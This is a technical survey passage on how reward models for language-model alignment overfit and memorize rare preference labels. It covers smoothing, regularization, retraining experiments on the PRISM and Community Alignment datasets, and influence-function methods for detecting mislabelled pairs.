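Shared parameters stop the divergence only when other labels push them in the opposite direction. If brevity is the model's only relevant feature and the brief answer won 200 of 1,000 other comparisons, adding the annotator's preference for the brief inheritance letter raises the brief answer's predicted chance of winning from 20.0% to 20.1%. But if the model also has a feature that is active only for brief inheritance letters, training can raise that feature's weight without affecting any other pair, and the gap can again grow without limit. A large network has room for many such features.

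Early stopping only slows the growth, but it slows it a lot. For one pair trained in small steps from equal scores, the gap *d* after an amount of training *t*, in suitable units, satisfies $e^d+d=1+t$. Reaching a gap of 2 takes about 8 units and reaching 6 takes about 408, nearly 50 times as much. Zhu and colleagues also show that after a single step on the whole dataset, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If option 3 won its only comparison, the three totals are about 461, −462 and 1, so option 1 stays well ahead, but an excellent answer that won its only comparison would also get just 1.

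Xie and colleagues found that a pair of answers produces a larger update to the model when the answers are dissimilar. They propose dividing each pair's update by the distance between the model's representations of the two answers, and report gains of over 5% on reasoning comparisons. This correction would enlarge the update from a lone pair of similar letters, whether or not the annotator chose correctly.

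Weight decay does stop the divergence. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which eventually grows faster than the loss falls. In the simplest case the parameter is the gap itself and the penalty is $\lambda d^2/2$, so a lone label's gap settles where

$$\lambda d = \sigma(-d).$$

With λ = 1, this gives a gap of 0.40. The same penalty reduces the gap between options 1 and 2 only from 1.00 to 0.995, because a thousand comparisons outweigh it. In practice the penalty applies to millions of parameters rather than directly to the gap, and a weak penalty may have little effect in a single pass. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gets a finite optimum in a similar way, using a prior whose penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1. The paper describes this as a guarantee against overoptimization, which seems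 too strong, since a finite gap can still have the wrong sign.

Bounding the scores has the same weakness. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and limits both the true rewards and the policy's parameters to between 0 and 1. Yet in some three-option problems, there is about a 10% chance that the policy loses more than 0.15 in true reward because of one misleading label. For several standard methods, no strength of drift penalty prevents this.

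Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a softer restraint: a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. This reduces extreme scores in their experiments, but it doesn't strictly cap the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, because scores of +100 and −100 still sum to zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that reward models underfit their labels in practice, and that this keeps the drift penalty working. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their models ranked a quarter of training pairs backwards. However, when Pukdee and colleagues trained a scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, the learned gaps averaged 9 to 11 points. Taken literally, gaps that large mean near-certainty, yet the models ranked only 74–82% of test pairs correctly.

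### What newer guarantees leave open

Several recent theorems show that reward learning succeeds with enough data, but their assumptions tend to leave out the rare comparisons that matter here. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model's predictions converge to the true preferences, but they cap how much each pair can add to the measured error because the uncapped error can diverge. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards are bounded and vary smoothly, and it averages the policy's losses over all prompts. The policy can therefore fail completely on a prompt that makes up one in a million requests and hardly affect the bound.

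Pukdee and colleagues come closest to a theory of rare comparisons. Their error bound also assumes bounded scores, and it is inversely proportional to "connectivity", which measures how well the comparisons link the answers that the model will later rank. With a separate score for each option, connectivity is a standard quantity from graph theory, and for the three-option dataset it is about 0.0015. Splitting the same number of comparisons evenly between the two pairs would raise it to 0.5 and make the bound over 300 times tighter. On real data, accuracy tracks connectivity less closely. The training set with the lowest connectivity to the test questions gave slightly better accuracy than the next lowest, and the set with the second-highest connectivity gave the best accuracy. Connectivity also describes a whole dataset, so a developer can't use it to decide which lone labels to distrust.

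### Letting the labels fade

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Every label starts at 1, meaning full confidence in the recorded choice. In each round, the reward model first trains on the current labels. Each label *y* then moves part of the way towards the model's new prediction *p* for that choice:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,p.$$

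A label $y$ below 1 has a finite best gap, $\log(y/(1-y))$, so after the first round the loss no longer pushes the gap towards infinity. The neural-network experiments used γ = 0.7. Suppose the first round brings the prediction for a common kind of pair to 0.90 and for a lone pair only to 0.55. Their labels become 0.93 and about 0.69, and the lone pair's label keeps falling towards one half if its prediction stays near there.

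The method relies on the scores and labels changing at different speeds. With many comparisons, the scores reach the observed preferences before the labels have moved much, but with few, the labels weaken before the scores have moved much. Training still has to end at the right time, because the scores for a pair with votes on both sides settle only when they are equal. For a pair with a single label, the paper's equations imply that the score gap instead settles where $d=\rho\,\sigma(-d)$, with ρ the speed of the scores divided by the speed of the labels. This is the same as the weight-decay condition with λ = 1/ρ.

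Zhu and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 10 and 20 options and 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfitted while the smoothed version kept improving, although they ran only one random seed. They then replaced the human labels in the public Anthropic dataset with choices simulated from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and trained smaller reward models on them. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the smoothed loss fell and then levelled off. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models began losing true reward after a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed ones kept gaining it.

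These results support smoothing as a general way to reduce overfitting, but they don't show that rare pairs caused the overfitting, because the experiments didn't separate rare pairs from common ones. The simulated annotators also shared the same true rewards, so no label recorded a minority value.

However, smoothing discounts a rare label whether it is right or wrong, and in the three-option example the lone label is right 73% of the time. If the model starts with equal scores, this does little harm to ranking, because even a small gap in the right direction ranks the pair correctly and counts as fitted in Feldman's theorem. But the policy learns less from a small gap. With β = 1, a gap of 0.05 changes the odds by only 5%.

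The harm is greater when the other data favor the wrong response. Suppose the model tends to reward warmth, so after the first round it gives the brief inheritance letter a predicted probability of 0.2. With γ = 0.7, the label drops from 1 to 0.44, and the second round trains the model to prefer the warm letter. The same reversal happens to any recorded choice with a prediction below about 0.29. This might be reasonable if the prediction came from an ideal learner, and 0.44 is close to the 0.40 that Bayes' rule gave for a label that is right 73% of the time. But smoothing makes the same adjustment when the prediction came from a shortcut, and repeats it every round, which erases almost all of the annotator's choice from labels that a model can fit only by memorizing them.

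Rashidinejad and Tian raise a related objection, that fading a label towards the current prediction doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to a good starting point. Their own "dynamic labels" fade so that preferences on poorly covered pairs stay near those of the starting model, while preferences on well-covered pairs still follow the data. Adding dynamic labels to the rest of their method raised win rates on a standard chat benchmark by 2 to 4 percentage points in four set-ups. Dynamic labels protect a good answer that one annotator wrongly marked down. But if the starting model writes inheritance letters that are too warm, the one label that could have corrected it has hardly any effect.

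## Retraining experiments on reward models: what they memorize

The standard loss allows a reward model to memorize a lone label, but that doesn't show that real reward models do. In July 2026, Verhoeven and colleagues reported a direct test in which they trained many reward models on different parts of the same data and compared the predictions for each preference pair with and without that pair in training. They know of no earlier study of memorization in reward models. Related work mostly studied verbatim memorization. For instance, *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) examined whether a coding assistant reproduces text from its training data. Some developers had noticed the problem, though. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, mentions that reward models "tend to suffer from high memorisation" and that their performance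 collapses on a second pass through the same data.

### Two collections of personal preferences

Verhoeven and colleagues used two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Both record individual people's preferences, without set criteria for a good answer.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, though the instructions steered some conversations towards their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating was recorded as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. Four ratings give six preference pairs, and the user margin is the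 difference between the two ratings in a pair.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment because language models tend to give answers too similar to reveal how people differ. For example, a bereaved user might want a reply that draws on their faith, but in tests on everyday prompts, only about 15% of ordinary sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. If none of the answers expresses a preference, no label can record it for a reward model to memorize. They therefore asked one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to write several answers at once that reflected different values, which raised the figure to 60%. Annotators picked the best of four answers without rating them, so each pick gives three pairs, each matching the chosen answer with one of the others.

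| | PRISM | Community Alignment, English subset |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 1,400 | about 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Average pairs per person | 41 | 178 |
| Models that wrote the answers | 21 | 1 |
| What people provided | a rating for each answer | a pick from four answers |
| People per prompt | one | usually one, but ten or more for some prompts |

### Training 25 reward models

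Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, leaving out about a fifth of the people each time, so that 20 models trained on any given person's pairs and 5 did not. For each pair, the training score is the average probability that the 20 models gave to the annotator's choice, and the held-out score is the same average for the other 5. The difference between the two is the pair's counterfactual memorization.

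Leaving out one annotator removes an average of 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in Community Alignment, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a single label. Suppose the annotator who chose the brief inheritance letter also chose brief answers to other prompts. A model trained without this annotator lacks those labels too, so some of the apparent memorization of the letter label is really the effect of the others.

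Verhoeven and colleagues think this matters little, because memorization varies much more among one person's pairs than between people. That suggests the high memorization scores don't all come from a few unusual people, but it doesn't show how much a pair's score depends on the same person's other labels.

The held-out scores are also noisy. If the prediction for a pair typically varies by 0.2 from one model to the next, the average over five models is still off by about 0.09. That is accurate enough to find patterns across thousands of pairs, but not to determine whether a reward model memorized one particular label.

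Each reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that is small by current standards, with about a billion parameters. The researchers kept those parameters fixed and trained low-rank adapters, which add about 2% more parameters. The studies they cite generally found less memorization with adapters than with training all of a model's parameters, so the experiments may understate how much a reward model trained that way would memorize.

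Held-out accuracy was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. The researchers made three passes to bring out memorization, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, as one would expect if the models had stored particular pairs. The researchers continued five of the runs for ten passes and concluded from the loss that those models had memorized all of their training pairs.

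Fitting after the first pass did slightly more harm than good. This is not strong evidence against Feldman's theory, because extra passes fit mistaken labels along with correct ones and widen the gaps on common pairs as well as rare ones. But it limits what we can learn from the experiments about the reward models developers use, which typically get one pass.

Commercial training can also remove unusual labels before a model memorizes them. *Command A* describes how Cohere trained its reward model in two stages. When an ensemble of reward models disagreed with a human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first, "lower quality" stage, where labels came from an ensemble.

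Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using ten training runs and leaving each pair out of two runs. Training scores rose a little and held-out scores barely changed, so the larger model memorized slightly more. As before, the same kinds of features were associated with memorization. They don't claim that this settles the question for models above 10 billion parameters.

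### The memorization map

Verhoeven and colleagues plot every pair with its training score on the horizontal axis and its held-out score on the vertical axis. The models rank pairs in the top right corner correctly whether or not they train on them, and get pairs in the bottom left corner wrong either way. The most heavily memorized pairs are at the bottom right, where the models agree with the annotator only after training on that person's choices. If reward models usually favour long, warm answers, the brief inheritance letter would be a good candidate for that corner.

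Most pairs cluster near the top right, and the researchers describe high memorization scores as rare. They don't report how many pairs exceed a threshold such as 0.5, and their description is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. With a held-out accuracy of 63%, the models rank more than a third of unseen PRISM pairs backwards. When those pairs are included in training, either many are still ranked backwards after three passes, as a quarter of training pairs were in Wang and colleagues' models, or a substantial number have high memorization scores. Feldman showed that average memorization equals the gap between training and test accuracy. That average would be 0.27, which is not small, if the models ranked a hypothetical 90% of their PRISM training pairs correctly.

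An earlier map, in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), looked quite different. The researchers tracked the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores over several passes through three other datasets. They did not retrain without the pairs, so their map shows which labels the models fitted but not which they memorized. Most gaps stayed close to zero, meaning that the reward models hardly learned most of the pairs. The extent of memorization evidently depends on the dataset and on how hard developers train the model.

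### Which features go with memorization

To find out what kinds of pairs reward models memorize, Verhoeven and colleagues automatically measured 84 features of every answer, including its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about people and models, then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's position on the map from the differences between its two answers. They used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from each feature.

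The table gives the average size of each main feature group's contribution to the score, but not whether the group raised or lowered it.

| Group of features | PRISM: training score | PRISM: held-out score | PRISM: memorization | Community: training score | Community: held-out score | Community: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
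| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, disclaimers and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Facts about the person | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise from using only five held-out models. These results are correlations, and nobody shortened an answer, retrained the reward models and checked whether memorization changed. A feature in the table may therefore only be correlated with the actual cause.

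### Strong preferences and the charge of misallocation

On PRISM, the training score rises steadily with the user margin, while the held-out score hardly changes except at the extremes. The reward models therefore memorize strong preferences more than weak ones.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They think an ideal reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and save memorization for low-margin pairs, such as those whose answers differ subtly or deal with controversial topics. They suggest that the loss encourages the opposite, because widening the score gap on an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the loss.

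A choice that was easy for the annotator isn't necessarily easy for the reward model. If it were, the held-out score would rise with the user margin, and on PRISM it mostly doesn't. A pair whose label the models predict with a probability of 0.95 without training on it can gain at most 0.05 from memorization, so the heavily memorized pairs must be ones that the models would otherwise get wrong or be unsure about. When a person felt strongly about such a pair, memorizing the label seems reasonable.

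Low-margin labels are also the least reliable. Kirk and colleagues say their slider adds some measurement noise, and they treat ratings within five points as ties when they rank the 21 models. But the reward models were trained on differences as small as one point.

Suppose each rating typically differs by 10 points from the one the person would give after careful reflection. The difference between two ratings is then typically off by about 14 points. If we know nothing else, an answer rated 5 points higher than another has about a 64% chance of being the one the person really prefers, and an answer rated 30 points higher has about a 98% chance.

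In the noisy version of Feldman's theory, these figures correspond to confidence margins of 0.28 and 0.96, so leaving the strong preference unfitted adds more than three times as much error. If the rest of the data make an ideal learner 70% sure that the annotator's choice is wrong, a 5-point lead raises the chance that the choice is right to only 43%, while a 30-point lead raises it to 95%, so the learner should fit only the strong preference. The theory thus gives the least reason to memorize weak preferences, which are the labels that Verhoeven and colleagues want reward models to memorize.

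"Misallocated" also suggests that memorizing strong preferences uses up capacity that would otherwise be available to weak ones. The experiments give little sign of that, since the researchers report that the models memorized everything after ten passes. The models may simply fit strong preferences sooner.

Verhoeven and colleagues are more convincing about contested topics, where a reward model needs to consider context. But memorizing individual labels seems a poor way to do that, because where people sincerely disagree, storing one person's choice moves the prediction away from the actual split in opinion. A large user margin doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that one person felt strongly, not that others would agree.

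### What other maps suggest about difficult pairs

Some researchers have mapped training data to choose which examples to keep, and their results are relevant to whether difficult pairs deserve more attention.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) sorted training examples for text classifiers by how the classifier's predictions on them changed during training. Many of the examples that a classifier consistently failed to learn were mislabelled. Training on others, for which the predictions kept fluctuating, improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of test data. Difficult examples therefore include both mistakes and useful borderline cases, and a developer can't tell from a small user margin which kind a pair is.

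Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on about half of each dataset, choosing pairs on which an earlier model had low confidence. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, most sharply on technical questions, from 70% to 59.5%. Having less data may explain some of the drop, but the result does not support the idea that focusing training on hard pairs improves reward models.

The best evidence for valuing close comparisons comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*. They trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used automatic quality scores to divide the data into thirds. In one setup, training on the third of the data with good, closely matched answers gave a win rate of 25.2% on a standard chat test, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset and 4.2% for the third with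 the largest differences in quality. But closely matched answers of poor quality gave only 5.2%, so the policy may have gained mainly from seeing good answers rather than from learning which of two good answers was slightly better.

The preferences in that experiment came from GPT-4. On a dataset with human labels, the corresponding win rates were all between 4.6% and 4.9%. Human labels on close calls may be too noisy to help much, but this dataset improved the policy very little no matter how Lee and colleagues divided it.

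### Where the margin pattern comes from

The PRISM training method could have produced part of the pattern by itself. Verhoeven and colleagues built the user margin into the loss, following a method from Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the margins into four equal-sized groups and assigned them values *m* of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the Llama 2 method, the loss on a pair with score gap *d* is

$$-\log\sigma(d-m).$$

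A pair with a large user margin therefore needs a larger score gap to reach the same loss. When the two answers have equal scores, the error factor that drives training is 0.73 for *m* = 1 and 0.50 for *m* = 0. At a gap of two points, the factors are 0.27 and 0.12. So the loss explicitly tells the model to learn strong preferences more thoroughly. Llama 2's developers reported that the term helped on clearly different answers and made performance worse on similar ones. (Verhoeven and colleagues' printed formula adds *m* instead of subtracting it, which would have the reverse effect, but this is probably a slip.)

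The similarity of the answers could also contribute. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, both answers come from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues report that these answers are more alike and have closer ratings. Xie and colleagues found that similar answers produce smaller training updates. Pairs with small user margins may therefore be harder to fit with the standard loss, whether or not fitting them would be useful.

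Community Alignment has no ratings, so its loss contained no margin term, yet user margin contributed more to memorization there than any other group of features. (On PRISM it came second, behind the model that wrote the answer.) This may not rule out the loss as the whole explanation, because "user margin" means something different on Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated it from how far people agreed on prompts that several of them had answered, so it measures agreement within a group rather than how strongly one person felt.

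Disagreement between annotators limits the training score. Suppose ten people compare the same two inheritance letters, and six choose the brief one. The reward model is trained on the same pair with opposite labels, and its loss is lowest when it gives the brief letter a probability of 0.6. More training can't bring the probabilities of all ten labels close to 1. Low-margin pairs like this will show little memorization under any loss that trains the model to predict preferences well.

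It is harder to explain why agreement should increase memorization. If all ten people had chosen the brief letter, a model trained without one of their labels would still have most of the other nine identical labels, and its held-out prediction should be nearly as good. The explanation might be how the researchers treated prompts that only one person answered, which make up most of the dataset, but the paper does not specify this. If a single answer counted as unanimous, a high "margin" would partly identify prompts with only one label, and the result would mean that reward models memorize lone labels more than shared ones. That would be the study's most relevant finding, but for now it is a guess, which the researchers could check by analysing the two kinds of prompt separately.

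### Traces of how the data were collected

In PRISM, memorization was most closely associated with which of the 21 models had written the answers. The reward models never saw the models' names, but each model has a recognizable style. The reward models' average scores for the 21 models closely followed the human ratings.

Verhoeven and colleagues say that reward models memorize the identity of the response model. More precisely, the reward models seem to have learned a general rule about which styles people like and memorized the exceptions. When a person preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, the held-out score fell sharply, while the training score fell only moderately.

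Such a rule is partly valid, since some models do write better answers than others. But a reward model may apply the average ranking to people or topics for which it is wrong. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking varied with both the participants and the topic. One version of Llama, for example, dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. A preference from one of these groups could look like an exception even if most of the group shared it.

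*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found a bias towards model-specific styles. This shows that general style preferences also occur in reward models stronger than the small research ones, but it doesn't show whether the stronger models memorize exceptions to those preferences.

In Community Alignment, all the answers came from one model, and facts about the annotator mattered more. This was mainly because reward models poorly predicted the choices of annotators with at most a secondary education, especially when the training data left them out. These annotators made up about 14% of the total and accounted for about 22% of the pairs.

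About nine in ten members of this group joined during a second recruitment wave in autumn 2025, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues organized to reach people under-represented in the first. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, partly because all annotators needed some English. The second wave consisted almost entirely of this group, so the effect of education can't be separated from that of the wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics the group discussed.

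The researchers conclude that reward models infer this trait from people's prompts and preferences and memorize it, but the results seem to support a different explanation. Each time the researchers left out a fifth of all annotators, most of the group stayed in the training data. If the group's members had shared a distinctive preference that the model could learn, it would have learned it from the remaining members and made good predictions for those held out. The poor predictions suggest that the models found no common pattern and memorized each person's choices more or less separately.

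The second wave's choices may have been more varied or noisier. Either would lower the held-out score and still leave the models able to memorize the labels. The researchers who collected the data tried to control noise with attention tests and audits, and removed more than 350 annotators, but those checks can't guarantee that the two waves were equally careful. The difference matters a good deal to a developer, because memorizing careless answers is a waste, but if the answers were sincere and unusual, the reward model is failing the people the second wave was meant to include.

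### Exceptions to shortcuts

Reward models also memorize pairs that are exceptions to their usual rules. On PRISM, length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the held-out score as to the training score. A model that hadn't trained on a person's choices relied heavily on a preference for longer, more complex answers. Training on those choices weakened that reliance, because the model could memorize the cases in which the person had preferred the shorter answer.

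This happened even though Kirk and colleagues had told the 21 models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing people's ratings. Longer answers still received somewhat higher ratings, and refusals received lower ones. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers, the relationship between length and memorization was weak and inconsistent.

Verhoeven and colleagues found the same pattern on PRISM in a second analysis that didn't rely on the 84 chosen features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal representations into a small number of recognizable features. In the most heavily memorized region of the map, the chosen answers were brief, sometimes a single word. In the region where the models did well with or without training on the pair, answers were typically long, neutral and fully compliant.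 Answers that took a position on politically charged topics tended to have moderate training and held-out scores. So the pairs most likely to reveal conflicts of values were not the ones that the reward models memorized most.

As with length, reward models readily predicted that people would prefer an answer that did what they asked, and had to memorize many of the exceptions. The clearest exceptions were preferred answers that contained a disclaimer or commented on the conversation itself. Preferences for outright refusals were less strongly linked to memorization, because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them.

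When a person chose an answer that accepted the framing of their question over one that challenged it, held-out predictions were worse than usual on both datasets, so the models had to memorize those choices too. This exception runs against the common worry that reward models favour flattery.

Exceptions need memorizing almost by definition. If the training score is high for most pairs, the pairs with the highest memorization scores will be the ones with the lowest held-out scores, which are the ones that break whatever rules the model has learned. The experiment is useful because it identifies those rules.

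Each held-out prediction came from a model trained on about four fifths of the people, and so on most of the other cases in which someone preferred a brief answer. The models still did badly when a new person preferred one, so memorizing the other exceptions evidently didn't help them predict when a brief answer is right.

One explanation is that the model stores exceptions individually and so never has to correct the rule they contradict, as *The Pitfalls of Memorization* describes. The other is that there was no better rule to find, because people sometimes prefer short answers for reasons that neither the prompt nor the answer reveals. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They balanced a dataset of answers to general questions so that longer answers did not win more often. The reward model's scores stopped favouring length, but its accuracy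 fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On technical questions, accuracy was still 61.9% with balanced data, so there the model had learned something other than length.

If the first explanation is right for the inheritance letter, a reward model could rank those two letters as the annotator did and still give a low score to a brief letter the next time someone needs one.

### Rare prompts

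None of these experiments measured how rare a prompt was. Verhoeven and colleagues did not count how many similar pairs each prompt had in the training data, so they can't say whether singletons in Feldman's sense had higher memorization scores than other pairs.

In about 1.2% of PRISM pairs, or roughly 700, only one answer was flagged as not being in English. When people chose the non-English answer, held-out predictions were much worse than usual but training scores were not, so the models had to memorize those choices. In about 0.6% of pairs, only one answer was flagged for violating a content policy. Obvious violations made the choice easier to predict, with or without training on it. Rare cases therefore don't always require memorization. It seems to depend on whether general rules already give the right result, as the long-tail theory predicts.

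PRISM would allow a better test. When Kirk and colleagues grouped its opening prompts by meaning, 70% fell into 22 topics, such as abortion, recipes and job searches, and the other 30% fitted none of them. Comparing the memorization scores of those two sets would be an easy first check, since Verhoeven and colleagues have already trained the models. Community Alignment could support a more controlled experiment. It has over 2,500 prompts for which at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers could keep one, two, five or all ten of the labels, retrain, and measure how quickly memorization of each label falls as more are added.

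## Data attribution: tracing a reward model's behaviour to single labels

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models per dataset to measure memorization, but they removed all of a person's labels together, not single labels. A developer with one large reward model can rarely train that many. Data attribution methods are meant to determine, from a single training run, how each example affected the model. The best known is the influence function, which comes from 1970s statistics and estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less.

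### From one reweighted label to a changed loss

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over *n* preference pairs. Now take a little weight, ε, away from one pair *m*, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,\ell_m(\theta).$$

At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1 the pair is gone. At the original minimum, the gradients of all the pairs cancel out. Weakening one of them leaves a small slope of $\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\nabla\ell_m$, and the parameters shift until everything balances again. With a single parameter, the shift is the slope divided by the curvature of the loss. With millions of parameters, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, *H*, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse:

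$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m.$$

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, give this derivation in full. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on another pair *q*, and setting ε to 1, gives the estimated rise in the loss on *q* if *m* had been left out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell_q^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m.$$

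Putting in the gradient of the preference loss given earlier, with *d* for the score difference and *p* for the predicted probability of the recorded choice, makes the influence of *m* on *q*

$$\frac{(1-p_q)(1-p_m)}{n}\;\nabla d_q^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla d_m.$$

A label therefore has a large influence on another pair if the model fits both imperfectly and the same change in parameters would widen both gaps. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar expression for methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

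Self-influence is the case where *q* and *m* are the same pair:

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{n}\;\nabla d^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla d.$$

Self-influence estimates how much worse the model would predict a label if the model had not trained on that label. Counterfactual memorization measures the same effect by retraining without the label, using probabilities instead of losses.

### Why self-influence can miss the most memorized labels

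The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in a label's weight to its complete removal, which is risky for a lone label. In the earlier weight-decay example, a label has its own parameter and its score gap settles where $\lambda d=\sigma(-d)$. Removing the label would return the gap to zero, so we can compare the true effect with the estimate. The figures are illustrative, not published results.

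| Penalty λ | Score gap | True rise in loss if the label is removed | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

With the weaker penalty, the model memorizes the label much more thoroughly, but the label's self-influence falls. Once the model fits a label well, the prediction error is close to zero, so reducing the label's weight slightly makes hardly any difference, even though removing the label entirely makes a big difference.

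Both rows could occur in the same model. If the two answers in one pair are ten times further apart in the model's internal features than the two in another pair, the penalty on their score gap is effectively a hundred times weaker. A ranking by self-influence could then put a strongly memorized label below a weakly memorized one. It's unclear how often this happens in real reward models, where most parameters are shared across labels and training usually stops after one pass.

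### Making the calculation affordable

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model with 42 million trainable parameters. The model's Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

Researchers first make the matrix safe to invert. A neural network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so they usually substitute the Gauss–Newton approximation, which never has negative curvature, and add a small constant called damping. Damping matters for rare labels because it has most effect in nearly flat directions, and a feature that only one pair uses is such a direction, since no other pair constrains it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that the low-curvature directions were essential for good estimates.

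One way to approximate the inverse is to sum a series. For a number *a* between 0 and 2, 1/*a* equals 1 + (1−*a*) + (1−*a*)² + …, and the same rule holds for a suitably scaled matrix, but adding up the terms can take thousands of steps. A faster method, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and describes its curvature with much smaller matrices, but this leaves an error that more computing can't remove. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined the two methods, using EK-FAC to make the series converge in hundreds of steps.

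Min and colleagues used a cheaper approximation called DataInf. The exact method averages the curvature over all pairs and then inverts the result. DataInf inverts each pair's contribution first and then averages:

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i}\left(I-\frac{v_i v_i^{\top}}{\lambda+v_i^{\top}v_i}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient for pair *i* and λ is the damping. The calculation now needs only dot products between gradients. Swapping the order isn't exact, and Min and colleagues warn that the error may grow with the size of the model.

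Storing the gradients is a separate bottleneck (*LoRIF*, 2026). For 100,000 pairs, Min and colleagues would have needed 15.6 terabytes. They compressed each gradient by shuffling its 42 million entries, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, dividing the list into about 65,000 bins and adding up each bin. The dot product of two compressed gradients approximates the original dot product because matching entries have the same sign, which multiplies to 1, while the products of unrelated entries in the same bin tend to cancel. Compression reduced storage to 24.4 gigabytes, and the influence scores correlated at 0.93 or higher with those from uncompressed DataInf.

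### Finding flipped labels

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) applied influence functions to a reward model's preference loss to trace how the training data affected trustworthiness. Min and colleagues later asked whether influence functions could find bad labels.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, making four passes over the pairs. In one experiment, they took a fifth of the pairs and always labelled the longer answer the winner, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. In another, they flipped 4.17% of labels towards the more flattering answer. They then scored every training pair by its estimated effect on a separate validation set, chosen to be free of the bias. The validation set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the one for flattery had 171 pairs in which the less flattering answer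 had won.

The area under the curve for detecting flipped pairs was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair is scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best of the other scoring methods reached 0.62 for length and 0.59 for flattery.

An area under the curve of 0.80 is good, but a developer would still have many labels to check. To catch 80% of the labels flipped towards length, the detector had to flag about a third of the unflipped ones. In a set of 15,000 labels, that is roughly 790 flipped labels and 4,700 unflipped ones.

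The length test was also easier than it looks. Every flipped label favoured the longer answer and every validation pair favoured the shorter one, so a detector could do fairly well by flagging every pair in which the longer answer won. Based on the paper's proportions, that rule would score between 0.64 and 0.70. Influence did better, so it must have picked up something besides length, but the fair comparison is with that range, not with 0.5.

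The more convincing test used the original, unflipped labels. Min and colleagues asked people to rejudge the 100 pairs ranked by influence as most harmful to performance on the short-answer validation set.

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful pairs | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

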